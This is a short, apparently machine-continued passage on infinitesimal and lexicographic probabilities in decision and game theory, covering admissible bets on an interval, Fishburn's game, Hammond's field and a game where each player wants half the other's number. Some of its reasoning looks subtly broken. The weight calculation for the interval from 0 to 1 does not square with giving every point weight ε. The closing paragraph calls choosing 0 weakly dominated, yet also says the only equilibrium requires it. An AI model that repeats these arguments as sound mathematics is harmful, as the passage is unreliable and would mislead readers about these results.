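In his early work on these preferences, Blume judged that the infinitesimal approach would generalise better than the lexicographic one. The results on infinite sets of states support him, at least if each level of an LPS must be a probability distribution.

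A simple belief about an opponent who picks y from 0 to 1 shows the advantage. The player gives each single number the weight ε and each interval without its end points its length minus ε. The whole interval from 0 to 1 then has weight ε + (1 − ε) + ε = 1 + ε, so we divide all the weights by 1 + ε. Every non-empty set made up of finitely many points and intervals has a positive probability. A bet that pays 1 except at y*, where it pays 0, has an expected payoff of 1 − ε/(1 + ε), so the player prefers a bet that always pays 1.

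This belief covers only bets whose payoffs change finitely many times as y varies. Pedersen and Alexander's result guarantees that an admissible ranking of all bets on y exists, but the proof uses the axiom of choice and does not specify one. If payoffs are continuous, an LPS with two explicit distributions is enough, so the larger number system adds little.

Letting players use infinitesimal probabilities in their strategies can also provide equilibria that vectors do not, as in Fishburn's game. With three or more players, Hammond's smallest field may be too small for this, because the equilibrium conditions involve products of probabilities and can require square roots, and the field has no square root of ε. Power series with fractional exponents include these roots.

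Infinitesimal probabilities do not help in the game where each player wants to choose half of the other's number. A player who assigns positive probability to every number the other might choose still avoids 0 because it is weakly dominated, but the only equilibrium in ordinary mixed strategies requires both players to choose 0.
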